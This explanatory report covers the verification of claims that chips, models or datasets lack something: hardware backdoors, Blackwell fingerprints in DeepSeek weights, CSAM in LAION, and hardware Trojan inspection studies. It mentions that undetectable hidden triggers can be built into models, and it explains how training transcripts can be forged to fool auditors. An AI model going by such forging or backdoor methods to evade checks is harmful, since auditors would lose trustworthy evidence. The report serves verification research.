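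Nvidia's claim was much harder to prove. Recording traffic for a month would show only that the chip sent nothing suspicious that month, and a shutdown function might stay inactive until it received a secret command. If the command were 64 bits long, a tester trying a billion possibilities a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Testing every possible 128-bit command would be infeasible.

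Inspecting the design would have been better than guessing commands. Nvidia could have let trusted engineers read the complete circuit design and the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. The engineers would then have needed to confirm that the chips on sale matched the design and ran the firmware they had read. Chinese customers would also have needed control over updates, because anyone who can issue updates that the chip accepts as genuine can add a function later. Nvidia had obvious commercial reasons not to disclose so much, and the Chinese government might not have believed the result.

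The two sides would also have had to agree on what a backdoor is. Data-centre chips normally report their temperature and faults to the operator's management software. PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (December 2025) mentioned that Nvidia had added optional software that data-centre operators can install to verify where a chip is. An optional feature that the owner controls is not a backdoor in Nvidia's sense, but a suspicious regulator could still take it as a sign that the hardware can support tracking.

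### The chips behind DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, has said less about its chips than the dispute over them suggests. Its clearest statement, in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), is that it trained V3, an older model, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The H800 was a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market, and could be legally exported there until the US tightened its rules in October 2023.

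A later paper from DeepSeek, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), makes the statement more believable. In the H800, Nvidia cut the speed of the links between neighbouring chips from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek describes how it worked around this, for instance by avoiding a method that splits individual layers of the model across chips and needs very fast links. A developer with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to do this, but the paper cannot rule out that DeepSeek owned both types.

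The allegations concern Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, which the US does not allow to be shipped to China. According to Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), The Information reported in December 2025, citing unnamed sources, that smugglers had dismantled Blackwell servers in other countries and sent them to China for DeepSeek. Nvidia called such smuggling "far-fetched" and said it had seen nothing to substantiate it. PhoneArena wrote that DeepSeek denied the report and said it used H800s and Huawei's 910C, but PhoneArena quoted no statement from DeepSeek.

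On February 23, 2026, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia. The official declined to say how the government knew this, but expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American chips (The Straits Times, *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*). DeepSeek did not respond. According to the official, DeepSeek also planned to say publicly that it had used Huawei chips (The Standard, *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*).

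DeepSeek released that model, V4, in April 2026, in a large Pro version and a smaller Flash version. The model card from DeepSeek (2026) does not mention training hardware. According to eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break* (2026), the technical report says DeepSeek had verified one of its methods for spreading work across chips on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, which is a statement about compatibility. Huawei said its chips were used for part of Flash's training, but DeepSeek did not specify whether it had also used Nvidia's, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. In these documents, DeepSeek did not claim that V4 was trained without Blackwell chips.

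Public technical evidence came in November 2026, from an analysis of the published weights by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit Unemployment Labs. The analysis uses the random numbers that a model starts from. A standard program generates them from a single number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. To save time, the chip divides the job among thousands of parallel workers, and the number of workers determines where each value ends up. Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, gives DePue's simplified example, in which the first of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 workers the same numbers go to positions 1, 41 and 81.

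The number of workers depends on how many processing units the chip has. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800, has 132 units. Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, depending on the model. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives a figure of 2,048 workers per unit, so Hopper would have 270,336 workers and Blackwell 303,104 or 311,296.

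Training changes most of these starting values, but a model's vocabulary may include symbols that never occur in the training text, and the weights for those symbols can stay unchanged. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced these unchanged weights. Some combinations will fit well by luck, and he calculated that the best accidental match would lie about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The best matches for the six Chinese models he linked to Blackwell lay between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it.

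DePue also ran the program on real chips. A Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's weights, while an H100 reproduced none. The Russian-language *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that, of the other 24 rows, 16 correlated strongly and training had partly changed 8. The result was reversed for the older V3, and the H100 matched all 57,344 surviving values. DePue also checked 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the method's results matched the disclosures every time. If those models are typical, the method's error rate is below about 12% with 95% confidence, and the tests on real chips make an error on V4-Flash much less likely than that.

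Strong evidence indicates that someone created V4-Flash's starting weights on a Blackwell chip. An AMD chip with about half of its units switched off can imitate the layout, but DePue ruled that out for V4-Flash because the values themselves differed, and he considers it very unlikely for the other five models. His code is public, and he says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he did not name, checked the results. As of mid-November, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*.

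Creating the starting weights is a tiny part of the work, however, and a developer can do it on one machine and train on others. *Leading Chinese AI Models Were Trained on Nvidia Chips* (Barmann, 2026) quotes the report as saying that the pattern "supports, without proving" the inference that Blackwell chips also did the training. Huawei's statement that its chips did part of the work on Flash is therefore compatible with DePue's result. DePue estimates that five training runs needed about 12,000 Blackwell chips, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000 (Barik, *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI*). This estimate assumes that the same type of chip did all the work.

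The weights also do not show where the chips were. The US official alleged that they were in a cluster in mainland China. However, a Chinese company could have rented Blackwell chips in another country, which was apparently legal when DePue published, a week before the US issued its November rule on remote access. A violation of export law therefore remains an allegation, although access to Blackwell chips is now hard to dispute.

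The fingerprint does not settle DeepSeek's older claim that it trained V3 on H800s either. An H100 reproduced V3's leftovers, but Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reports that the H800, the H100 and the newer H200 share one pattern, so an H800 would have reproduced them too. The method confirms that V3 started on a Hopper chip, but not which type.

The lack of a Blackwell pattern would be weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on Blackwell chips. DePue found Hopper patterns in the latest models he examined from Alibaba, Tencent and several other Chinese developers, and those models may well have been trained on Hopper. But now that the method is public, a developer can create its starting weights on a permitted chip or overwrite the unused rows before publishing. The traces in V4 probably survived because nobody at DeepSeek knew about them.

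### Two image datasets

In 2022, the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion web addresses of images with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. LAION said it had filtered out illegal content before publication.

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory tested whether LAION's training data was free of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He could not lawfully collect and look at such images, so he selected entries that LAION's own software had scored as very likely unsafe and sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with fingerprints of known abuse material. He then searched for entries similar to the matches, and child-protection specialists in Canada verified some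 of the results.

Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, about one in every 1.8 million, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. A verifier drawing images at random would need more than five million for a 95% chance of finding one, so a sample of ordinary size would almost certainly have contained none. The targeted search found them because it started with entries that LAION's software had already flagged. Thiel thought his count was too low, partly because many links had died and the lists of known images are incomplete.

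LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and from Stanford, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. LAION claimed only that the new dataset was free of *known* links to suspected abuse material, which another organisation can check against the same lists. The dataset could still link to abuse images that are not on any list, and the content at a linked address can change after the check. The cleaning did not change models already trained on the original dataset.

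When Adobe introduced its image generator, Firefly, in March 2023, it said it had trained the first model on its own stock-photo library, openly licensed work and material whose copyright had expired. Adobe promoted Firefly as safe for commercial use, in contrast to competitors that had trained on images scraped from the web.

Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that about 5% of Firefly's training images had come from AI generators, including Midjourney, one of those competitors. Contributors had uploaded them to Adobe's stock library, which Adobe used to train Firefly. This was discovered without analysing the model, because Adobe staff had mentioned the AI-made images in online groups for contributors and the company confirmed their use to Bloomberg. Adobe said that the images were only a small part of the data and that its moderators check every image submitted to the library for trademarks,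 recognisable characters and artists' names.

Adobe's original statement may have been correct, because it had a licence from the person who uploaded each image. But those licences didn't cover the images Midjourney had trained on. A customer who chose Firefly to avoid scraped art got a model trained partly on the output of another model that was trained on scraped art. Whether this breaks the claim depends on whether it covered only Firefly's own training images or also the data used to train the models that made them, which Adobe had not specified. The exact number of AI-made images is also uncertain, because contributors label such images themselves and some may not have done so.

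### Composer 2 and its base model

Cursor, a US company that makes an AI coding tool, released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. Users noticed references to Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and asked for an explanation. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026).

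Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also names Kimi K2.5 as the parent model. Cursor continued training it on a large collection of mostly code, then trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base, which would mean Cursor used about three times as much computing as had gone into Kimi K2.5. Composer 2 still clearly descends from Kimi K2.5.

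A product name in a model's output or settings is only a clue, because models can pick up other models' names from web text. Cursor's admission proved that its model was built on Kimi, without any of the statistical tests that researchers have developed for tracing a model's descent. The case is less of a scandal than some headlines implied, because Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to build on, and Cursor initially didn't mention the base model but never falsely claimed there was none. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor also based the next version, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5.

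The admission covers only one parent model, so it cannot establish that Cursor used no text from other companies' models in the later training. DeepSeek's card for V4 is also unclear on this point, because the field for model dependencies contains "N/A". That could mean that there are none, or that DeepSeek did not think the question applied. The US official who made the allegation about Blackwell chips also said that DeepSeek had probably trained V4 with the help of American models.

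### Why cases do not add up to a rate

Cases like these do not show how common false claims of absence are, because investigators choose to check claims that already look suspicious. Suppose that companies make 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false, and that investigators examine the 20 most suspicious and find that 12 are false. Sixty per cent of the checked claims are false, compared with 5% of all claims. If 500 of the 1,000 claims were false, checking the 20 most suspicious might well still turn up 12 false ones.

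The publicly known cases are also a selective sample. A teardown that finds only permitted parts rarely makes the news, and a firm that sells its analyses may never publish it. DePue's work is closer to a survey, because he also reported models without a Blackwell pattern. But it covers only developers that publish their weights, and such a developer may have made no claim to test, as with V4.

To estimate how often claims of absence are false, someone would have to draw claims at random and check each one with a test whose sensitivity is known. An agency could do this for the packagers' statements about high-bandwidth memory by buying 100 attested chips on the open market and opening them. If none contained the memory, the agency could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of such chips do. Claims about training data have no equivalent of opening the package, and the agency would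 first need access to the developers' records.

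## Experiments in inspecting chips for hidden or altered circuits

An agency may be able to check the chips it buys for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) without opening them. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial X-ray scanners typically resolve details of 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, far smaller than a memory stack. The agency could scan as many units as it liked and still use them afterwards. Tracing a die to its factory takes longer because it requires a teardown like those done on Huawei's processors. But a foreign die differs from the expected one almost everywhere, so the difference is hard to miss.

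Adding or replacing a handful of the millions of logic cells on a digital chip can be enough to change what the chip does, so an inspector has to check every cell to rule out a hidden change. Logic cells are small standard blocks of transistors that each perform one simple operation. On a chip made with a 28-nanometre process, a cell takes up less than a square micrometre on average.

### Comparing a chip with its design

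Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tried this on four complete chips. A chip's transistors lie beneath its layers of wiring, so the team worked from the back. They milled away most of the silicon and chemically etched off the rest to reach the underside of the logic cells. They then took several thousand pictures with a scanning electron microscope and used software to stitch them together.

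The design file gives the type and position of every cell. To align it with the picture, the team mirrored and rotated the coordinates, because the microscope images the chip from behind, and then corrected a slight distortion from the stitching. A program could then crop each cell from the picture and label it with its type from the design file.

Where the design has only filler, which closes gaps between logic cells, the program looked for vias, the tiny vertical metal connections that show up as bright dots. Dots in these areas suggest that someone has added a logic cell. Everywhere else, the program compared each cell with a reference picture of the same cell type and flagged poor matches for a person to examine. The reference pictures came from the same chip, so the team didn't need a second chip that was known to be clean.

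The experiments relied on a trustworthy design file. If the designer added the hidden circuit, it will be in the file too, and the chip will match. The pictures also cover only the chip's lowest layers, so they would not show a change confined to the wiring above.

The inspection destroys the chip, so the verifier has to assume that the chips still in use are like the ones in the laboratory. How safe this assumption is depends on where the alteration happened. A factory prints a design onto silicon through a set of masks, and a change to the masks appears in every chip made with them, so a single sample could reveal it. If somebody slips a few altered chips into a clean batch, the sampling formula applies. It may require thousands of checks, each of which destroys a chip.

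### Forty planted differences

The researchers could not build hidden circuits into finished chips, so they changed the design files. Thorben Moos had designed the four chips during his doctorate and had them manufactured. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that he later edited the designs so that they no longer quite matched the chips. His colleagues then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

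Each chip differed from the edited file at ten random positions. At four of them the chip had a logic cell where the file showed filler, and at the other six the file showed the wrong type of cell.

| Process | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
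| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 differences. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Ruhr University Bochum reports about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. The team's slides give 517 alarms and 3.4 million cells, but that cell count probably includes filler cells. Either way, one person could look through all the flagged images in a day.

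Dust and debris affected 161 cells and caused some of the false alarms. On the 28-nanometre chip, a single hair can cover a whole row of cells. The covered cells are left unchecked, which matters more than the extra work from false alarms when the aim is to show that a chip has no hidden or altered circuits.

The overall success rate of 92.5% overstates how well the method works on newer chips. For replaced cells at 28 nanometres the rate was 50%, and with only six attempts the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Editing the file instead of the chip probably made little difference to these rates, since the program only compares the file with the chip. Choosing the cells at random may have had a larger effect, because an attacker would pick replacements that are hard to see.

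### Cells that look alike

The Bochum team hoped that a better microscope and better software would find the missing three. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same pictures to find out whether they were the problem.

The researchers reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. For each type of cell, they lined up 50 examples and kept only the vias that most of them shared, which removed dirt and noise. They could then score how similar two types are. For example, if two cells have 16 vias in total and 12 of them match the position of a via in the other cell, the score is 12/16, or 0.75. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical.

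To inspect a chip, their program checks whether each cell fits another type better than the type named in the design file. It found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the original method had missed. It raised fewer false alarms than the original check for replaced cells at 28 nanometres (91, down from 343) and 90 nanometres (30, down from 136), but slightly more at 40 nanometres (16, up from 11). At 65 nanometres it raised more than 5,000, because it misidentified bright blemishes in those pictures as vias. The researchers recommend using the two methods together because they fail for different reasons.

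Even though all 24 changes were found, the true miss rate could be as high as about 12%, or 39% for the six cells at 28 nanometres alone. These were also the same randomly chosen changes as before.

Dorschel and colleagues then compared all the cell types with each other. A library is the set of standard cells that a factory offers its customers. All four libraries contained cells that do different things but look nearly or exactly alike from the back. The 28-nanometre library had five pairs with identical via patterns, and the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one each. The 65-nanometre library had none, but its closest pair scored 0.97. Most of the lookalikes are logical opposites, so one outputs a 1 where the other outputs a 0.

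A sharper image of the same features cannot distinguish two identical patterns. Dorschel and colleagues conclude that better microscopes will reduce noise but won't solve the problem on their own. Smaller manufacturing processes may make the problem worse. The average similarity between cell types was about 0.36 in the three older libraries and 0.5 in the 28-nanometre library. The researchers expect similarity to keep rising as processes shrink, although they had only one library at 28 nanometres.

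Their data also show that this leaves about 0.7% of the test chip's cells unchecked. The five identical pairs at 28 nanometres involve nine cell types, which account for 9,631 cells on the chip. The design file shows where these cells are, so an inspector could report that the rest match the design and list the ones they could not verify from the pictures.

Dorschel and colleagues propose keeping such cells out of the design. Design software already lets engineers forbid particular cells, and they can usually build the same function another way. When the researchers excluded all nine types from a small 28-nanometre processor, its area grew by 0.013%, and its speed and power use worsened by less than 0.05%. An attacker at the factory could still take a forbidden cell from the library, but would have to put it in place of a cell that looks different, so the inspection could detect the swap.

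A buyer can easily check that a designer has followed this advice by searching the design file for the forbidden types. The advice doesn't help with chips that already exist, and it covers only swaps between cells of the same library, the kind of attack the study considered. A factory can also change how a transistor behaves by altering the chemical treatment of the silicon, without changing any visible shape. Some microscope techniques reveal this, but the researchers expect them to be costly and difficult to use across a whole chip, and see no practical defence against a factory that can alter the chip in any way.

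### When the designer is the suspect

In the dispute over Nvidia's H20, the Chinese regulator suspected Nvidia, the chip's designer, so a perfect match between the chip and its design file would not have resolved that suspicion. Baker and colleagues point out that when a verifier distrusts the designer, someone must also show that the design contains no backdoor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that international inspectors could evaluate chip designs and then check a few randomly selected chips against them.

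Software can help people read a chip's design. Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* (2026) describes VeriChat, a tool from the University of Florida. Its developers hid a circuit that leaks a secret key in a small building block for encryption hardware. VeriChat flagged several memory elements that such a block should not need, and a formal check then proved mathematically that the design could leak data. But the developers knew the circuit was there, and the block was tiny compared with a processor.

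A formal check can also prove that no input will ever make a design leak a given secret. Such a proof would be real evidence that the design contains no hidden flaw, at least for the property the inspectors thought to specify. Baker and colleagues describe these proofs as laborious and hard to apply to complex hardware, though they expect progress in AI to reduce the work involved.

### Inspection that leaves the chip whole

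X-rays pass through a chip, so in principle they can show its inside without destroying it. But most published experiments at the resolution needed for logic cells begin by cutting or thinning the sample. Fonseca and colleagues thinned a sample to about 12 micrometres, then imaged it with a laboratory instrument at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres. The chip was made with an old 130-nanometre process. Scanning some 1,200 cubic micrometres took just over ten hours, though they estimate that two would have been enough.

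Much finer images come from synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that produce very intense X-rays. The record at the Swiss Light Source is 4 nanometres, but according to EPFL's *X-ray world record*, the sample was a piece less than 5 micrometres across, cut from a commercial chip. Collecting the data took 40 hours. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that an upgrade to the accelerator could in theory reduce this to one hour. A large AI die measures about 800 square millimetres, equivalent to some 40 million such pieces. At an hour each, one instrument would need more than 4,000 years to image them all.

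Other teams have imaged larger regions in less detail. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) used 2,000 scans of a 16-nanometre chip, for which earlier work had reported a resolution of 19 nanometres. Because the beam enters at an angle, some features along the depth of the chip remained ambiguous. *BeST* (2026) reconstructed part of a 40-nanometre microcontroller in cubes 8.8 nanometres wide, after thinning the chip from the back. The team behind the 4-nanometre record is working on faster methods, but Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues write in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that this kind of X-ray imaging is still too slow for large-scale inspection.

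Electrical tests are far quicker. A functional test feeds signals into the chip and checks the outputs, and manufacturers can run it on every unit. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, consider it almost useless for detecting changes that preserve the chip's normal behaviour, such as a circuit that stays inactive until it receives a rare input.

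However, even a dormant circuit may draw a little power. Engineers can use side-channel measurement, which means measuring a chip's power consumption or electromagnetic radiation while it works, and compare the result with what they expect. *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) notes that manufacturing variation between chips can mask the effect of a hidden circuit, and that noise further reduces the measurement's sensitivity.

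The engineers also need to know what a clean chip looks like. According to *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026), most electromagnetic methods rely on measurements from known-good chips or on labelled examples. A verifier who distrusts the factory may have neither. Some methods avoid the need for a reference by grouping chips with similar measurements, but they work only if at least one chip in the set is clean. If someone altered the masks, every chip has the same extra circuit and none stands out.

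Thummala and colleagues therefore propose power measurement as a middle stage of screening. It is fast enough for large numbers of chips, so laboratories can reserve the destructive methods, which take days to weeks per device, for chips whose readings look odd. This is a sensible way to find altered chips, but a normal reading is weak evidence that a chip has no hidden circuit, because nobody knows how often the measurement would miss a circuit of a few cells.

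Of the inspection methods that a chip survives, lasers come closest to the precision of an electron microscope. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so a laser can reach the transistors through the back of the chip. In *Trojan Awakener*, Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021) stopped the chip's clock, varied the supply voltage slightly and recorded the reflected light. The recording shows which transistors are switched on, and dormant circuits show up as well. The method revealed changes to a single logic gate on programmable chips made at 28 and 20 nanometres.

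Krachenfels and colleagues first had to take a reference image of the chip while they knew it was clean. Their method can therefore show that nobody has reprogrammed a chip since a trusted party last examined it, but it can't show that the chip was clean when it left the factory.

### Scaling up to AI processors

Nvidia says its Rubin processor has 336 billion transistors. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) adds that they sit on two dies of around 800 square millimetres each, made with a 3-nanometre process. The Bochum team needed 36 hours to photograph just under one square millimetre of its 28-nanometre chip. At that speed, one microscope would take almost seven years to photograph both Rubin dies. The smaller features would also need finer images. If each pixel had to be four times smaller in both directions, the work would take sixteen times as long, or more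 than a century.

Baker and colleagues suggest dividing the layers, the sampled chips and even sections of a single layer among many microscopes, which would require more equipment and destroy more chips. With a hundred microscopes, inspecting one processor would take about a year instead of a century.

The number of false alarms would grow too. If a cell contains ten transistors on average and the program raises false alarms at the same rate as it did for Dorschel and colleagues at 28 nanometres, a chip the size of Rubin would produce about two million of them. At ten seconds each, checking them would take one person nearly three years of full-time work. The false-alarm rate at 3 nanometres may well be higher.

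Inspectors could make the task manageable by examining only part of the chip. Baker and colleagues mention the hardware security module, which stores the chip's secret keys. Inspecting it would be worthwhile if the verifier intended to rely on it, but finding no hidden or altered circuits there would provide little evidence about the rest of the processor.

Inspecting chips from the back is also becoming harder. At the 2-nanometre node, manufacturers are starting to move the power wiring to the back of the chip, and Electronics360's *Debugging backside power delivery* (2025) explains that the dense metal blocks infrared light. Laboratories that look for manufacturing faults have the same problem, so the industry has a reason to solve it. *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (2025) describes a way to strip the metal off.

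Some manufacturers deliberately block access to the back of the chip. In November 2026 AMD announced programmable chips with a second die bonded over the entire back, and TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that the chips will not start if anyone removes it. AMD wants to stop attackers from reading secrets with a laser, but the second die also blocks an inspector's laser. An electron microscope does not need a working chip, so a laboratory should still be able to remove the second die and inspect the chip destructively.

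## What theory says a model or a training record can prove

Most obstacles to inspecting a chip are practical, such as the time microscopy takes, but inspecting a trained model also has mathematical limits. Different datasets can produce the same weights, so even a verifier with unlimited time cannot tell from the weights alone which data the developer used. Under common cryptographic assumptions, a developer can also build a hidden trigger into a model that no feasible test will find.

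### Different data, same step

The result about datasets comes from research on machine unlearning. European data protection law lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, and a developer may then have to remove a record's effect on a model that has already learned from it. The developer is then claiming an absence, that nothing in the current model comes from that record. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) examined what could prove such a claim.

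Their argument starts from the way a training step combines the examples in a batch, or minibatch. The step uses the average of their gradients:

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_b) / b

Here η is the step size, b is the number of examples in the batch, and g₁ to g_b are the gradients of the individual examples. Each example affects the step only through the average, so two batches with the same average gradient change the weights in the same way.

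Different training batches can produce the same weight update, even in a model with a single weight w. Suppose the model learns the typical value of some numbers. Its error on a number x is ½(w − x)², so the gradient is w − x. If w is 0 and the step size is 0.1, the batch {2, 6} has gradients of −2 and −6, which average −4, and the new weight is 0.4. The batch {3, 5} has gradients of −3 and −5, which also average −4, so the new weight is the same. If 6 is a restricted item, a developer who trained on {2, 6} can write {3, 5} in the training transcript, and a verifier who repeats the step will find nothing wrong.

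Real models have many more weights, and a substitute batch has to match the average gradient for every one of them. Suppose the toy model had a second weight that learned the average of the squares. The squares of 2 and 6 average 20, while those of 3 and 5 average 17, so the verifier would notice the swap. Larger batches give the developer more possible substitutes. For example, {1, 5, 6} could be swapped for {2, 3, 7}, which has the same sum and the same sum of squares.

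Thudi and colleagues call this substitution forging. The developer keeps every checkpoint and rewrites only the list of data. The verifier can't insist on a perfect match, because computers round their results and an honest repeat may differ slightly, so the forged batch only has to come within some tolerance ε. Large batches make this easier. If σ² is the variance of the gradients of single examples, summed over all weights, the chance that a random batch's average lies at least ε away from the overall average is at most

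σ² / (b × ε²)

If σ² is 1 and ε is 0.1, that is 10% for batches of 1,000 examples and 0.1% for batches of 100,000. Large batches from the same source therefore produce nearly the same step, whichever examples they contain.

From this, Thudi and colleagues proved that forging is possible for any tolerance above zero. Almost every dataset is part of a larger one, and a developer can replace that larger dataset in the transcript with another that shares none of its items. The proof assumes that the developer can choose the batch size and collect new data indefinitely. No real developer can do both, so the theorem does not show how hard it would be to forge the transcript of a particular model.

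They also tried it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. To remove one image from the transcript, they drew many random batches from the remaining images and kept the one that produced the training step closest to the original step. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights differed from the recorded ones by about a millionth. Even when they restricted the search to 1,000 images in total, the difference stayed below one ten-thousandth.

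They conclude that a developer can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it followed. A verifier who has only the weights cannot settle whether they depend on a particular book, because training with or without the book could produce the same weights. The developer can instead claim that it ran a specific program on specific files, starting from a specific random number. This claim is either true or false of a particular run, and if the list of files is complete and the book is not on it, the developer did not train on the book. The verifier still needs evidence that the run took place as described.

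### How good the substitutes are

Later researchers questioned whether forging would deceive a careful verifier. An honest repeat of a training run differs from the original mainly because graphics processors add rounded numbers in whatever order is fastest at the time, and a different order can give a slightly different total. A verifier can measure how large these differences normally are and reject anything larger.

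In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) tested four small models trained on tables, images or text. They repeated each recorded training step ten times and compared the largest difference between repeats with the errors that forged batches left. For the digit-recognising network, honest repeats on one type of processor differed by only about a hundred-millionth, so an error of a millionth would stand out.

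| Number format in training | Part of the batch replaced | Forging error compared with the largest honest error |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | All of it | At least 10,000 times as large |
| 16-bit (float16) | All of it | At least 10,000 times as large |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | All of it | About 100 times as large |
| 32-bit | 1 example in 2,000 | From about 10 to nearly 100,000 times as large |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 1 example in 100 | Similar, or about 10 times as large |

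Replacing whole batches is therefore easy to detect. Replacing a single example is harder to detect because the rest of the batch stays the same. It is hardest to detect when the model already predicts that example well, because the gradients of the example and a suitable substitute are then both close to zero. But an example normally comes up once in every pass through the data, and the developer has to replace it each time, including early in training when its gradient is still large.

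The largest of the four models had 5.7 million weights, so it is uncertain how far these results apply to large language models. Developers usually train those in bfloat16 or an even coarser format, with very large batches, and may use a document only once. These practices all make it easier to hide a single document. But a language model rarely predicts a new document so well that the document's gradient almost vanishes.

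The verifier also has to choose the tolerance. Suliman and colleagues describe a verifier who repeats the steps on an RTX 4090 processor, sees differences of a hundred-millionth and sets the tolerance there. If an honest developer trained the model on a Tesla V100 instead, the differences can reach a millionth, and the verifier would wrongly reject the transcript. With a tolerance of a millionth, the verifier would accept it, but would also allow a forger errors a hundred times as large.

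### When the match has to be exact

A verifier with the original hardware, software and random seeds can avoid this problem by allowing no error. When Suliman and colleagues switched off the processor's automatic choice of calculation order, repeats on the same hardware matched exactly. With no error allowed, the forger needs a batch that gives exactly the same step, which means solving one equation for every weight in the model.

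*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), the main study of this strict case, gives conditions that a verifier can quickly check at a checkpoint. If they hold, they prove that no other batch from the dataset leads to the same next step. *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (Baluta, 2023) reports that all 55 checkpoints tested, from three small image networks, were unforgeable when the calculations used 26-bit precision. Earlier researchers had considered such checkpoints forgeable because they accepted an approximate match.

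Baluta also found that differences of about 10⁻¹⁴, caused only by the order of additions, made training runs diverge within five passes through the data. A forger can avoid this divergence because the forged transcript keeps the original checkpoints, and each step starts from one of them. A verifier could repeat many steps in a row to let a forging error grow, but on different hardware the rounding errors in an honest run would grow too.

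These checks cover only substitutes from the existing dataset, and a forger could also make up new data. Suliman and colleagues proved that this cannot work for fully connected networks, a simple type of classifier, if each batch contains a single example with an ordinary label. No two different examples give the same gradient. With larger batches, exact substitutes exist in unlimited numbers whenever

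d × b > h × (d + b)

where d is the number of input values per example, b is the batch size and h is the number of units in the network's first layer. For digit images of 28 × 28 pixels, d is 784. If h is 100, a batch of 115 images is large enough. If the first layer has at least as many units as there are input values, the condition never holds, although other kinds of substitute may still exist.

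However, the equations allow pixels to take any value, while an image file contains only whole numbers from 0 to 255. A verifier can easily reject a batch with impossible pixels. Nobody knows an efficient way to find a solution that is also a valid image, and Suliman and colleagues suspect that there is none. A forger working with text would face a similar restriction, because the substitute text has to consist of actual characters.

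Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare suitable substitutes are when an approximate match is enough. Under fairly mild mathematical conditions, the volume of data that can replace a given example shrinks in proportion to

ε^((d − r)/2)

Here r is roughly the number of directions in which the example can change with little effect on the gradient. If d is 12 and r is 2, reducing the tolerance tenfold makes the set of substitutes 100,000 times smaller. Random data will almost never fall into that set. Dixit and colleagues conclude that a forger would need unusual data, which statistical tests could in principle detect.

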